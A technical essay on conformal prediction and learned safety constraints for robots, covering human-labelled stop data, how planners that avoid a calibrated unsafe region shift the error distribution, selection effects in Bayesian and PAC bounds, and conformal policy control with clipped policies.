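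They fitted the warning system 20 times, each time on 30 unsafe and 100 safe runs chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four compression methods. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and a nonlinear version of it had fewer false alarms than the other two, a neural network trained on the same few runs and a large pretrained image model. Each split leaves only 15 unsafe runs for testing, and all 20 splits reuse the same 45 unsafe runs, so these results support the guarantee less strongly than the collision experiment, which collected new data each time.

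### Missed alarms and false alarms

An alarm that is always on never misses a failure, so limiting the miss rate isn't enough to make a warning system useful. With a single threshold, the user can fix either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, and the other then depends on how well the score separates safe from unsafe states. Feldman and colleagues fix the miss rate and measure false alarms only in experiments.

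In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already calibrated warning systems this way, with as few as 1/ε data points. Their method starts from a given numerical measure of safety, such as a predicted distance to an obstacle. Feldman and colleagues learn the measure from the stopped runs, so the approach can be used where nobody can write one down.

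Many other failure detectors limit false alarms instead. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only normal runs of a two-armed robot, so calibration requires no recorded failures, but the detector isn't guaranteed to notice a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accepts the same limitation for its own detector, partly because frequent false alarms make a system impractical. It also points out that nobody can guarantee detecting failures in unfamiliar situations without failure data or assumptions about those situations.

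The same work concludes that if false alarms are rare, a warning probably indicates an unfamiliar situation, but this doesn't follow if such situations are even rarer. Suppose one run in a hundred goes wrong, and the detector catches all of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other runs. Then 1,000 runs will produce 10 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. An operator who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore them, and then a low miss rate offers little protection.

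In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit both error rates at once for robot policies that follow written instructions using camera images. They look for thresholds that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, keep the false alarm rate below one limit and the timely detection rate above another. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes by the moment an annotator marked as the start of the failure. They also bound the probability that an alarm is real.

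On tasks like those used for calibration, both limits held every time the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held for only 40% to 86% of certified thresholds, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors tested. A guarantee on both error rates also requires calibration data from both successful and failed runs, and a score good enough for some threshold to meet both limits. Podolinsky and colleagues annotated 3,180 runs. By contrast, Feldman and colleagues can always find a threshold with 25 error states if ε is at least 1/26, but that threshold may raise alarms almost everywhere.

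The nearest-neighbour method also gives a running measure of how suspicious a state is, the conformal p-value, which is the smallest ε for which the state lies outside the region. It equals (m + 1)/(N + 1), where m is the number of error states whose αᵢ is at least as large as the state's score. With 25 error states and m = 12, the p-value is 0.5, which means that about half of all error states would look at least as unusual among the known ones. An operator could easily misread this as a probability of one half that the state is unsafe. A low value is good evidence that the person would not stop the run there, but a high value can also occur at a state that safe runs often visit. To turn the p-value into a probability of being unsafe, the user would also need to know how often safe runs produce such scores and how common unsafe states are.

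### The labeller's judgement

The theorem takes the true constraint to be whatever the labeller would stop. If the labeller never notices a thin cable across the room, no error states will lie near it and the system may never warn about it. The guarantee would still hold, because it applies only to runs that the labeller would have stopped. The method can also learn preferences that no collision checker contains. An author stopped 52 of a separate set of 100 simulated flights, some of them because the quadcopter passed too close above a table.

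An erratic labeller does less harm to the guarantee than one whose standards drift. An erratic labeller might stop a run sometimes at two metres from a wall and sometimes at one, depending on mood. If the mood varies in the same way during deployment, the error states are still independent draws from one distribution, so the proof still holds, though the region will probably be larger and raise more false alarms. If the labeller becomes stricter during the session, the early stops no longer resemble the later ones and the guarantee fails.

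Feldman and colleagues suggest detecting such a change by computing a p-value for each new stop as it arrives and using these values to bet against the assumption that all the stops come from one distribution. If the winnings keep growing, the assumption is probably false, and the user can start a new data set from that point.

Similar problems arise when two people label the data. Feldman and colleagues propose building one region from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's error states it contains. If both regions contain a share close to 1 − ε, the user can pool the data. Otherwise the user keeps both regions and raises an alarm when the robot enters either one. Each region's guarantee holds for its own labeller, and the union contains both regions, so it limits the miss rate for both labellers.

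The check has to work in both directions. Suppose one labeller stops the quadcopter two metres from a wall and the other waits until it is one metre away. The strict labeller's region will probably contain the lenient one's error states, since they are closer to the wall. The lenient labeller's region will probably not contain the strict one's error states, because the lenient labeller's safe runs pass through them. The union then behaves much like the strict labeller's region, and the lenient labeller will regard many of its alarms as false.

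When two labellers disagree, pooling their data would give a guarantee only for the mixture. If each supplies half of the stops, a pooled region with 80% coverage could catch all of one labeller's stops but only 60% of the other's. Fitting a separate region for each labeller avoids this but leaves less data for each region. If 25 stops are divided into 12 and 13, the lowest enforceable miss rate rises from 3.8% to 7.7% for the labeller with 12 stops and 7.1% for the one with 13.

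The check is also unreliable with so few stops. If two labellers with identical standards each supply 12 error states and ε is 0.2, the share of one person's states in the other's region would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, assuming coverage varies roughly as it does in split conformal prediction. A share of 65% could therefore come from a real disagreement or from chance. Keeping both regions is safer when the cause is unclear, but it causes more false alarms. The experiments don't show how well the procedure handles real disagreements, because each human-labelled data set has labels from only one author.

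## What happens when a planner avoids the conformal set

The region of suspected unsafe states is calibrated for a particular distribution of errors. A planner that treats this region as an obstacle, instead of only raising an alarm there, changes that distribution. This policy-induced shift can make a correct guarantee useless even though the learned constraint stays the same.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, of which 200 are unsafe. The learned constraint accepts all 800 safe plans and rejects 190 of the unsafe ones, so it misses ten unsafe plans, or 5%, and accepts 810 plans in total. A planner that picks an accepted plan at random violates the true constraint 1.2% of the time. But if those ten are shortcuts with a higher reward than any safe plan, an optimiser picks one of them every time. The 5% is still correct, because it is the share of unsafe plans that the constraint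 misses, not the probability that the optimiser's plan is unsafe.

A planner that optimises better by searching more plans is more dangerous here, even though every plan it considers has passed the same check. If it draws ten accepted plans at random and keeps the one with the highest reward, it ends up with a shortcut 12% of the time. With 100 draws, it does so 73% of the time.

The risk is unlikely to stay at 1.2% as the planner searches harder. It would if reward were unrelated to safety, but a constraint worth learning changes an optimiser's behaviour, and it can do so only where breaking it would earn more reward. Kim and colleagues use this premise to infer constraints from experts. Unsafe plans that the learned constraint wrongly allows tend to keep this reward advantage.

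### Steering a quadcopter around the region

Feldman and colleagues measured this effect in their simulated room with four unknown obstacles. The planner uses model predictive control, so at every step it plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. They built the region from 25 error states with ε = 0.1, changed the planner in four ways, and flew each version 50 times.

| Change to the planner | Collision rate |
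|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Constrained: a very high cost for entering the region | 32% |
| Penalised: a cost ten times lower for entering the region | 30% |
| Safety critic: a learned risk estimate, which the controller minimises when it exceeds 0.1 | 50% |
| Backup: follow a past safe run after an alarm | 14% |

The region contains at least 90% of the original policy's error states on average. With the constraint in place, 32% of runs crashed, compared with the 5% or so that would have crashed if the constraint had removed those collisions and changed nothing else.

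Quadcopters that would have flown into the front of an obstacle now bend around the region's edge, and some hit the obstacle's corner instead. The original policy rarely hit the corners, so the 25 error states contain little information about them. In the first version of the paper, Feldman and colleagues explained that the constraint concentrates flights near the boundaries of the unsafe sets, where collisions are more likely. If the planner obeys the constraint perfectly, every remaining error lies outside the region, so the region's coverage of the new errors is zero.

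The safety critic hardly helped. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that its recovery policy searches for actions with low predicted risk and so finds states and actions unlike any in the data, where the prediction is wrong. This would be the same selection effect with a different learned function. The comparison puts the critic at a slight disadvantage, because the method it comes from normally collects several hundred error states and then keeps improving through further trials.

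The backup controller uses recorded safe runs that never enter the region, which the user stores before deployment. The original policy flies the quadcopter until one of its planned states falls inside the region. The backup then takes over and steers towards the nearest stored run while avoiding the region. It returns control once the quadcopter is close to that run and the time of the predicted alarm has passed, or after a fixed number of steps.

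This preserves the calibration for as long as possible, because nothing changes before the first alarm. We can split the collisions into two groups:

Pr(collision) = Pr(collision without an alarm) + Pr(alarm, then collision).

If the planner's model predicts the next state accurately, the conformal guarantee limits the first term to ε times the original failure rate, which is 0.1 × 52% = 5.2%. Nothing limits the second term. The backup controller could fail to reach the safe run in time, and when it hands back control, the original policy may resume from a state it would never have reached on its own. Feldman and colleagues assume that collisions after an alarm are rare, so they call the 5.2% a heuristic guarantee.

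The backup collided in seven of 50 runs, well above 5.2%. If the true rate were 5.2%, seven or more collisions would occur less than 2% of the time. A larger test was more favourable. It used 20 new data sets for each of ten values of ε, with 25 runs per data set, and the backup's collision rate was close to ε times the failure rate. The other three methods improved little or not at all as ε fell. The first version of the paper reported 6% for the backup and 36% for the constrained planner, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the backup did much better than the constrained planner in both versions.

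Feldman and colleagues then flew a real quadcopter 30 times, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. They built the region from the 100 simulated flights that an author had labelled, and set ε to 0.096 for a heuristic failure rate of 5%. The original planner already had some obstacle avoidance, because a planner with none crashed so often that it left no safe runs to follow. With the backup, the quadcopter flew higher above the table and no longer went through the ladder. Its states mostly stayed outside the region, and the occasional exceptions may come from differences between simulation and hardware.

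These flights show that the method can run on a real quadcopter and change its behaviour in the intended direction. They can't confirm the 5% failure rate, because even 30 flights with no unsafe ones would only rule out rates above about 10%.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Less drastic changes, such as new starting positions, may leave the errors fairly similar to the old ones. The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let F be the distribution of error states during calibration, F′ the distribution after the change, and d the total variation distance between them.

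Once the data are in, the region C is one particular event, so its probability can't fall by more than d:

F′(C) ≥ F(C) − d.

Averaged over data sets, coverage is at least 1 − ε − d. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a conformal rule for when to stop a solver. With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.2, the bound is 75%.

Feldman and colleagues state a weaker bound:

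coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

With N = 25 and the same ε and d, the lower bound on coverage is 0.95 − 0.962 × 0.36, or about 60%. At least one copy of the paper prints the theorem with a ≤ sign, which would make 60% the maximum coverage. This must be a misprint, because the proof in the appendix derives a lower bound, as does the theorem it relies on, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). A shift can also leave coverage unchanged or raise it, for instance if the new errors cluster where the old ones were densest.

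Barber and colleagues derive the extra loss by swapping the new case with one picked at random. Among any N + 1 scores, at most a fraction ε lie above the conformal threshold, so a case picked at random from the N + 1 is a miss with probability at most ε. To apply this to the new case, we swap it with the random pick and bound how much the swap changes the distribution of the whole data set. Before the swap, the old position holds a draw from F and the new position a draw from F′, and the swap reverses this. At each position, we can couple the draws before and after the swap so that they agree with probability 1 − d. Both pairs agree with probability (1 − d)², so the swap changes any probability by at most 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d². One pick in N + 1 is the new case itself and needs no swap, which gives the factor N/(N + 1).

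This argument also works when every calibration case has its own distribution, as in data that drift over time. Error states recorded from one policy share a single distribution, so the simpler bound applies and 60% is needlessly pessimistic. The simpler bound also holds for each data set separately, so it remains valid when F′ depends on the data, as it does when a planner avoids a region built from them. The step to 2d − d² assumes that the new error is independent of the old ones.

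Neither bound gives the constrained planner a useful guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the region contains about 90% of the old errors and none of the new ones, so d is at least about 0.9. The simpler bound then guarantees only that coverage is at least zero.

Barber and colleagues recover some coverage under drift by giving older cases less weight, with weights fixed in advance. This helps almost not at all after a change of policy, because all the calibration cases come from the old policy and are equally far from the new one. Lowering all their weights raises the relative weight of the new case, which must stay at or below ε for the threshold to be finite. In the example, lowering the weights could therefore reduce the factor N/(N + 1) only from 0.96 to 0.95.

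Measuring the distance between distributions of the score, rather than of the state, can tighten the bound further. A conformal rule uses only the score, so changes in the state that don't affect the score don't matter. Feldman and colleagues point out that a region defined by position alone ignores any change in velocity, though it may also raise more false alarms. Because the rule only checks whether the score is below a threshold, the relevant distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions of the score. This is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and it is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which bounds based on total variation can't establish 90% coverage at any setting of α, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version can for large samples.

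All of these bounds require a quantity that the calibration data don't provide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical unless the two densities are known. An operator who has already seen many errors under the new policy could estimate its coverage directly and wouldn't need the bound.

### Failure modes missing from the data

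Sometimes an operator knows roughly how the errors will change. A quadcopter may hit the same pillars as before, but hit some of them more often. F and F′ are then mixtures of the same failure modes with different weights. Feldman and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between them is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. If all the recorded errors come from the lower half of a room, and after a change 20% come from the upper half, the distance is at most (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

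This case also shows how loose the 60% is. Suppose the region misses every error in the upper half and 5% of those in the lower half. The overall miss rate is 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 24%, just within the 25% that the simpler bound allows, while the theorem allows about 40%.

Feldman and colleagues tested such changes by varying how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room. They built each region from 25 errors with ε = 0.05, using data in which 0%, 25% or 50% of the starts were in the upper half. They then measured the miss rate under five test mixtures, ranging from no upper starts to all upper starts. The regions built with 25% and 50% upper starts kept a miss rate near 5% throughout. The miss rate for the region built without upper starts rose steeply as upper starts became more common in the test mixture.

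The total variation bound doesn't explain the good results. Raising the share of upper starts from 25% to 100% can produce a total variation distance of 0.75, for which the theorem allows a miss rate of 95%. Limiting the miss rate of each mode separately gives a simpler and better explanation. The overall miss rate during calibration is the weighted average of the modes' miss rates, and it is at most ε. A mode with weight w therefore has an expected miss rate of at most ε/w, since a higher rate would by itself push the average above ε. For a mode that supplies a quarter of the recorded errors, this limit is 0.05/0.25 = 20%, however common the mode later becomes. For a mode that supplies half of them, it is 10%. The calculation gives no limit for a mode that supplies none of the recorded errors.

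A few examples of each kind of failure are therefore more useful to an operator than an accurate forecast of how often each kind will occur. But a planner that avoids the region makes some failures more common, such as clipped corners, which were too rare under the old policy to appear among 25 errors.

### Bayesian probabilities for a plan chosen from the data

A Bayesian chance constraint behaves better under selection. The posterior is conditional on the data D, and once D is fixed, so is the plan v(D) that the planner computes from it. If the planner accepts only plans with a posterior safety probability of at least 95%, then

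Pr(v(D) is safe | D) ≥ 0.95

for every data set, however many plans the planner compared. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, attributes the general argument to the statistician A. P. Dawid: a posterior is already fully conditional on the data, so it makes no difference whether someone picked the quantity of interest before or after seeing them.

However, the posterior must account for everything the planner uses to choose. In the example with 810 accepted plans, an accepted plan has a 1.2% probability of being unsafe, but an accepted plan with the highest reward has a 100% probability. A posterior that ignores the link between reward and danger is therefore correct for a random accepted plan but badly wrong for the one the optimiser chooses.

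The argument also needs the right prior and likelihood. Yekutieli shows in a simulation how much the prior matters. He generated 100,000 parameters, most of them close to zero, and measured each one with noise. A standard test then selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. With the prior that had generated the parameters, 95% posterior intervals contained 95.3% of the selected parameters. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the intervals contained 95.1% of all 100,000 parameters but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

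The same thing can happen to a planner that chooses among routes. Suppose the routes' true safety margins are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where a positive margin is safe, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is 3. Under a flat prior, the margin exceeds 3 − 1.645 = 1.36 with 95% probability. Under the correct prior, the posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the probability that the margin exceeds 1.36 is only 58%. This is because an estimate of 3 is more likely to come from a moderately safe route with a large positive error than from an exceptionally safe route.

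Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, and that standard Bayesian modelling of the estimates can correct for this. Here, the correct prior does so by lowering the estimate from 3 to 1.5.

Statisticians disagree about what to do when no reliable prior is available. Yekutieli adjusts the Bayesian calculation for selection if the prior is flat. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) presents the case for leaving the posterior unadjusted and treats the failures as a sign of a badly specified prior. The danger for a planner is the same under both views. A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel, or one fitted as if a careless demonstrator were optimal, can give probabilities that look well calibrated when checked at random states but are too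 optimistic at the states the planner selects.

Even with the right prior, selection matters if it affects which data get recorded. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) distinguishes choosing among results after seeing all of them, which needs no adjustment if the prior is known, from repeatedly measuring the same unit until the result falls in some range, which needs one. An engineer might, for example, measure one of the routes above until the estimate is positive and record only that last value. If that value is 1, the usual posterior mean is 0.5, but the mean drops to 0.1 once the likelihood includes the discarded measurements. Yekutieli works out the same calculation for students' test scores.

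### PAC bounds for a plan chosen from the data

A PAC bound for a single plan doesn't automatically hold for a plan selected from many. An operator who tests one plan in 59 random environments and sees no failures can claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails in at most 5% of environments, because a plan with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048). But if a planner puts 100 plans through the same test, all with a failure rate just above 5%, about five will pass by luck. The planner then picks one of these, so the operator's claim about the chosen plan is false.

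The remedy is a bound that holds for all 100 plans at once. By the union bound, each plan then needs 99.95% confidence, which takes 149 environments without a failure instead of 59. The planner can use any rule to choose among the plans that pass, and the claim still holds with 95% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds do the same for infinite sets of policies.

What the failure rate averages over also matters. In the example with 1,000 plans, the 5% was an average over unsafe plans, and the planner chooses the plan. Greater confidence in that figure would not help, because the ten shortcuts exist even if it is exactly right. In the 59-environment test, the rate is an average over environments for a given plan, and the planner doesn't choose the environment. This is why the bounds of Kim and colleagues and of Majumdar and colleagues tolerate policy-induced shift.

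Neither kind of bound is guaranteed to hold after the environments change unless it is adjusted. If every cost lies between 0 and 1 and the new distribution is within total variation distance d of the old one, the expected cost can rise by up to d. For d = 0.2, a PAC-Bayes bound of 5.8% on the error rate becomes 25.8%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves that the PAC form of conformal coverage can also fall by up to d, the same as the marginal form. The PAC form's protection against unlucky calibration sets therefore does not extend to a planner that changes the distribution. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this problem for groups of robots that update their safety margins, since new margins lead to new control policies and so to new scores.

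One solution is to fix the policy before calibrating. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) does this for a decision-maker who picks the action with the best worst-case outcome in its prediction set. One part of the data trains the prediction models, and a second part determines which action the decision-maker takes in each situation. A third part then calibrates the prediction sets, but only within a family of sets that all lead to the same actions. Calibration therefore can't change the policy, so the coverage holds for the policy the decision-maker follows. If the second step goes badly, the decisions get worse, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

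Feldman and colleagues' constrained planner could get a valid alarm in a similar way. The operator would freeze the planner and repeat the labelling and calibration on its flights. The resulting second region would have a guaranteed miss rate for this planner, provided the planner doesn't steer around that region too. If the planner has to keep adapting, the calibration must account for the change, either by reweighting the old data, as Prinster and colleagues do, or by widening the margin at each policy update, as in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025).

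## Conformal policy control and the distance from a safe policy

Feldman and colleagues' constrained planner lost its guarantee because its behaviour changed after calibration. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, calibrates the size of such a change, so that a new policy departs from a safe one only as far as data from the safe policy can justify. It extends conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

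Coverage records only whether a case failed, whereas a loss can also record how bad the failure was. For the quadcopter, let the loss be the share of a flight spent above the true speed limit, so the largest possible loss B is 1. The operator wants an average loss of at most α = 0.1 and has n = 99 calibration flights. Under conformal risk control, the operator picks the smallest safety margin at which the 99 losses plus B total at most α(n + 1), which is 10. The mean calibration loss can therefore be at most about 0.091. If every loss is 0 or 1, the rule allows nine failures among the 99 flights and gives the ordinary conformal threshold, the 90th smallest score.

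To see why this works, suppose someone also knows the new flight's loss and picks the smallest margin for which all 100 losses average at most 0.1. By exchangeability, the new flight is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at that margin is at most 0.1. The operator doesn't know the 100th loss and uses 1 in its place. This can only raise the average, so the operator's margin is at least as wide as that person's. If a wider margin never increases the loss, the operator's expected loss is also at most 0.1.

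The proof also requires that the loss at the most cautious setting, such as staying on the ground, never exceeds α. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which derives controllers from requirements in ordinary language, relies on the same assumptions. If the losses are independent and have no jump at any setting fixed in advance, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 8% in the example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. Its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target.

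### When more caution raises the loss

The last step of the proof fails if a wider margin can increase the loss. This can easily happen with a planner, because a wider margin might send the quadcopter around the front of an obstacle and into its corner. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B.

Suppose each of 5,000 settings violates the constraint on a random half of all flights, independently of the others. With nine calibration flights and α = 0.1, the rule accepts a setting only if it had no violations. A given setting passes with probability 1/512, but at least one of the 5,000 almost certainly passes, and any setting that passes will still violate the constraint on half of all new flights.

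One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds, but the rule may become very conservative. Prinster and colleagues apply the same idea to the average loss instead of to each loss. Their search starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones and stops before the first setting at which the average, including B, exceeds α.

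This is less conservative, but it doesn't guarantee a risk of α, as Prinster and colleagues show with three cases. Let α be 0.1 and B be 0.15.

| Setting | Loss in case 1 | Loss in case 2 | Loss in case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Bold | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Most cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three cases serve for calibration, and their losses may total at most 0.15. If case 1 is the new one, the other two pass at every setting, so the search ends at the boldest. If case 2 is new, the search ends at the bold setting, and if case 3 is new, it ends at the cautious one. The new case has a loss of 0.15 each time, because leaving it out of calibration lets the search end at the setting where its loss is highest.

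The excess is small if no single calibration case has much influence on the search. Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, and swapping one calibration case moves the chosen setting by at most ε on average. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most α + Kε. A user who knows K can compensate by aiming for a stricter level.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) gives similar bounds for settings with several parameters. These bounds depend on how much the risk changes when the new case joins or leaves the calibration set. Prinster and colleagues consider stability under swaps a generally weaker requirement, but their search is at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's one-parameter method. Neither result therefore replaces the other. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also studies finite-sample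 guarantees for this problem.

Prinster and colleagues tested their search on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions. Another model had split each answer into claims. The system keeps only claims whose confidence score exceeds a threshold, and the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. This loss isn't monotone in the threshold. If an answer has one false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 keeps all three and gives a loss of one third, while a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false claim and gives a loss of 1.

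For targets between 0.5% and 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The search kept at least as many true claims as the version with separately monotonised losses, and often many more. It also kept more true claims than Learn Then Test, though Learn Then Test provides a stricter PAC guarantee.

These results support the search empirically but don't apply the bound. The loss jumps whenever the threshold removes a claim, so it isn't smooth enough for a useful K. GPT-3.5-Turbo also produced the truth labels by comparing each claim with a reference answer, so the experiment measures control of the claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo labels false, which may differ from the claims that are false.

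### Reweighting old cases

When the policy changes, the calibration cases no longer resemble the new case. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to correct for this if the old and new distributions of inputs are known up to a constant factor. Suppose 80% of calibration flights took place in open halls and 20% in corridors, but the next job is split equally between the two. Each open-hall flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each corridor flight gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the ordinary proof, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. With the correction, each case's probability is proportional to its weight, so the conformal threshold becomes a weighted quantile.

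The speed limit in a given place must follow the same distribution as before. Every kind of place in the new job must also have been possible during calibration, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally as absolute continuity. If the old distribution had no corridors, no weight could make up for the missing data.

This method requires a new distribution that doesn't depend on the calibration data. A system that learns from its data and then chooses what to try next violates this condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem feedback covariate shift and extends conformal prediction to one round of such feedback. In the paper's setting, a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones, so the proposals depend on the measurements.

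*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), an earlier paper by Prinster and other co-authors, extends the correction to many rounds. To find the probability that a given case is the new one, the method adds up the probabilities of all the orders in which the data could have arisen with that case last, then divides by the total over all orders. The calculation is exact but rarely feasible, since even 20 cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

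Conformal policy control uses such weights to choose the policy itself, instead of building prediction sets for a fixed one.

### Clipping the new policy

Conformal policy control starts with two policies, each of which assigns a probability to every action a in a context x. The safe policy has an expected loss of at most α. The new one may come from any training method and may be unsafe. The clipped policy lies between them:

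π_β(a | x) = min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x)) / ψ,

where ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wherever the likelihood ratio of the new policy to the safe one exceeds β, the formula cuts it back to β before dividing by ψ.

Suppose there are two actions. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the new one with probabilities (0.2, 0.8). With β = 2, the first action keeps its probability of 0.2 because its cap is 1.8, and the second drops from 0.8 to its cap of 0.2. Dividing both by their sum, ψ = 0.4, gives (0.5, 0.5). If only the second action can violate the constraint, and does so 30% of the times it is chosen, the risk is 3% for the safe policy, 24% for the new one and 15% for the clipped one.

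The name "likelihood-ratio bound" for β is slightly misleading, because the division by ψ comes after the clipping. In the example, the clipped policy chooses the second action five times as often as the safe policy, even though β is 2. This doesn't affect the risk calculation, because the calibration uses the final probabilities.

To run the clipped policy, the system draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability min(1, β × π_safe/π_new). It always keeps the first action and keeps the second a quarter of the time, so it needs 2.5 draws per kept action on average. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy is usually more efficient. Neither policy needs retraining, so a user can change α later with only further calibration and sampling. Clipping can make an unsafe policy usable, which a held-out test cannot do because it can only accept or reject a finished policy.

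### Choosing β from the safe policy's data

The data consist of actions taken by the safe policy and the loss that followed each one. For a candidate β, action i gets the weight wᵢ, its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The candidate passes if

(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α,

where w_max is the largest weight that the next action could have. This rule assumes the worst about the next action, both in its loss and in its weight. If all the weights are 1, it is the rule of conformal risk control. The search starts with a β so small that the clipped policy equals the safe one, and raises it until a candidate fails.

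The search runs in this direction because the risk may not always rise with β. Raising β might first favour a dangerous action and then a harmless one, so a candidate with a higher β could pass even if a more cautious one failed.

In the two-action example with α = 0.1, someone who knew the true risks would choose β = 1, which gives the second action a probability of one third and makes the risk exactly 10%. If the safe policy has taken 100 actions and ten were the second action, the result depends on how many of those ten violated the constraint.

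| Violations in ten | Chance of this number | Chosen β | Use of second action | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 8 (no clipping) | 80% | 24% |
| 1 | 12% | 2.2 | 53% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.69 | 26% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.41 | 17% | 5% |

Averaged over all possible numbers of violations, the true risk is about 9%, which is within the target. But about 15% of data sets contain at most one violation, and for these the risk is well above the target. A marginal guarantee permits such cases. With 1,000 actions in the same proportions as the row with three violations, the search would choose β = 0.96, and the true risk would be 9.7%.

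Reweighting uses much more information than a bound based on total variation distance. At β = 2, the clipped policy is at distance 0.4 from the safe one, so the bound limits the risk only to 3% + 40% = 43%. The reweighted data estimate the actual risk of 15%, because they show which action causes the violations. A system that computes its own action probabilities already has the weights, while an outside observer would have to estimate them. Reweighting doesn't require knowing how the world will respond to an action, provided the response stays the same.

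### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the clipped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε limits the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. If β₁ and β₂ are the values before and after the swap, the relative change is |β₁ − β₂| divided by the smaller of the two. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

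In the table row with three violations, turning one of the seven harmless second actions into a violation would lower β from 0.69 to 0.51, a relative change of 34%. Swapping one first action for another would not change β. ε averages over which case is swapped, so it can be much smaller than 34%, but it is probably not negligible when a few rare actions determine the result.

The proof also needs the policy to change smoothly with β, and clipping ensures this. If β changes by a factor of c, the probability of any action changes by at most the same factor. The bound for ordinary losses requires smoothness in the environment, which users usually can't check, but this one requires it only in the user's own policy. Users still don't know ε, because it depends on how the losses are distributed. The algorithm targets α itself, so the guaranteed level is somewhat higher than the one the user requests.

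The theorem also assumes that the user has a safe policy whose true risk is at most α, although a loose α allows a mediocre one. The safe policy's own data must pass the rule. If they fail, the search can't start and the algorithm falls back on the safe policy. All the policies must also give positive probability to the same actions, because if the safe policy never takes an action, the cap for that action is zero and the clipped policy can't take it at any β.

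The likelihoods must be computable, which excludes many planners. A language model assigns a probability to each output, but a planner that searches for the best route usually doesn't, because its policy is implicit in the search. Estimating the likelihood ratios is possible but hard in large action spaces, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that estimation errors invalidate the guarantee.

The distribution of contexts must also stay the same, which is a serious restriction for a robot because its actions affect the states it meets later. One solution is to treat a whole flight as a single action and the starting situation as the context. The likelihood ratio for the flight is then the product of the ratios at each step, provided the dynamics don't change. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the safe one to choose the action taken at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole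 flight is about 3,300. Clipping would then keep the robot close to the safe policy unless its data included many similar flights.

### Approximate weights

The theorem holds for exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. To avoid summing over all orders of the data, they treat past actions as independent draws from a mixture of all the past policies. In the first round, all the data come from the safe policy, so the mixture is exact. In later rounds, the approximation ignores that each policy depended on earlier results.

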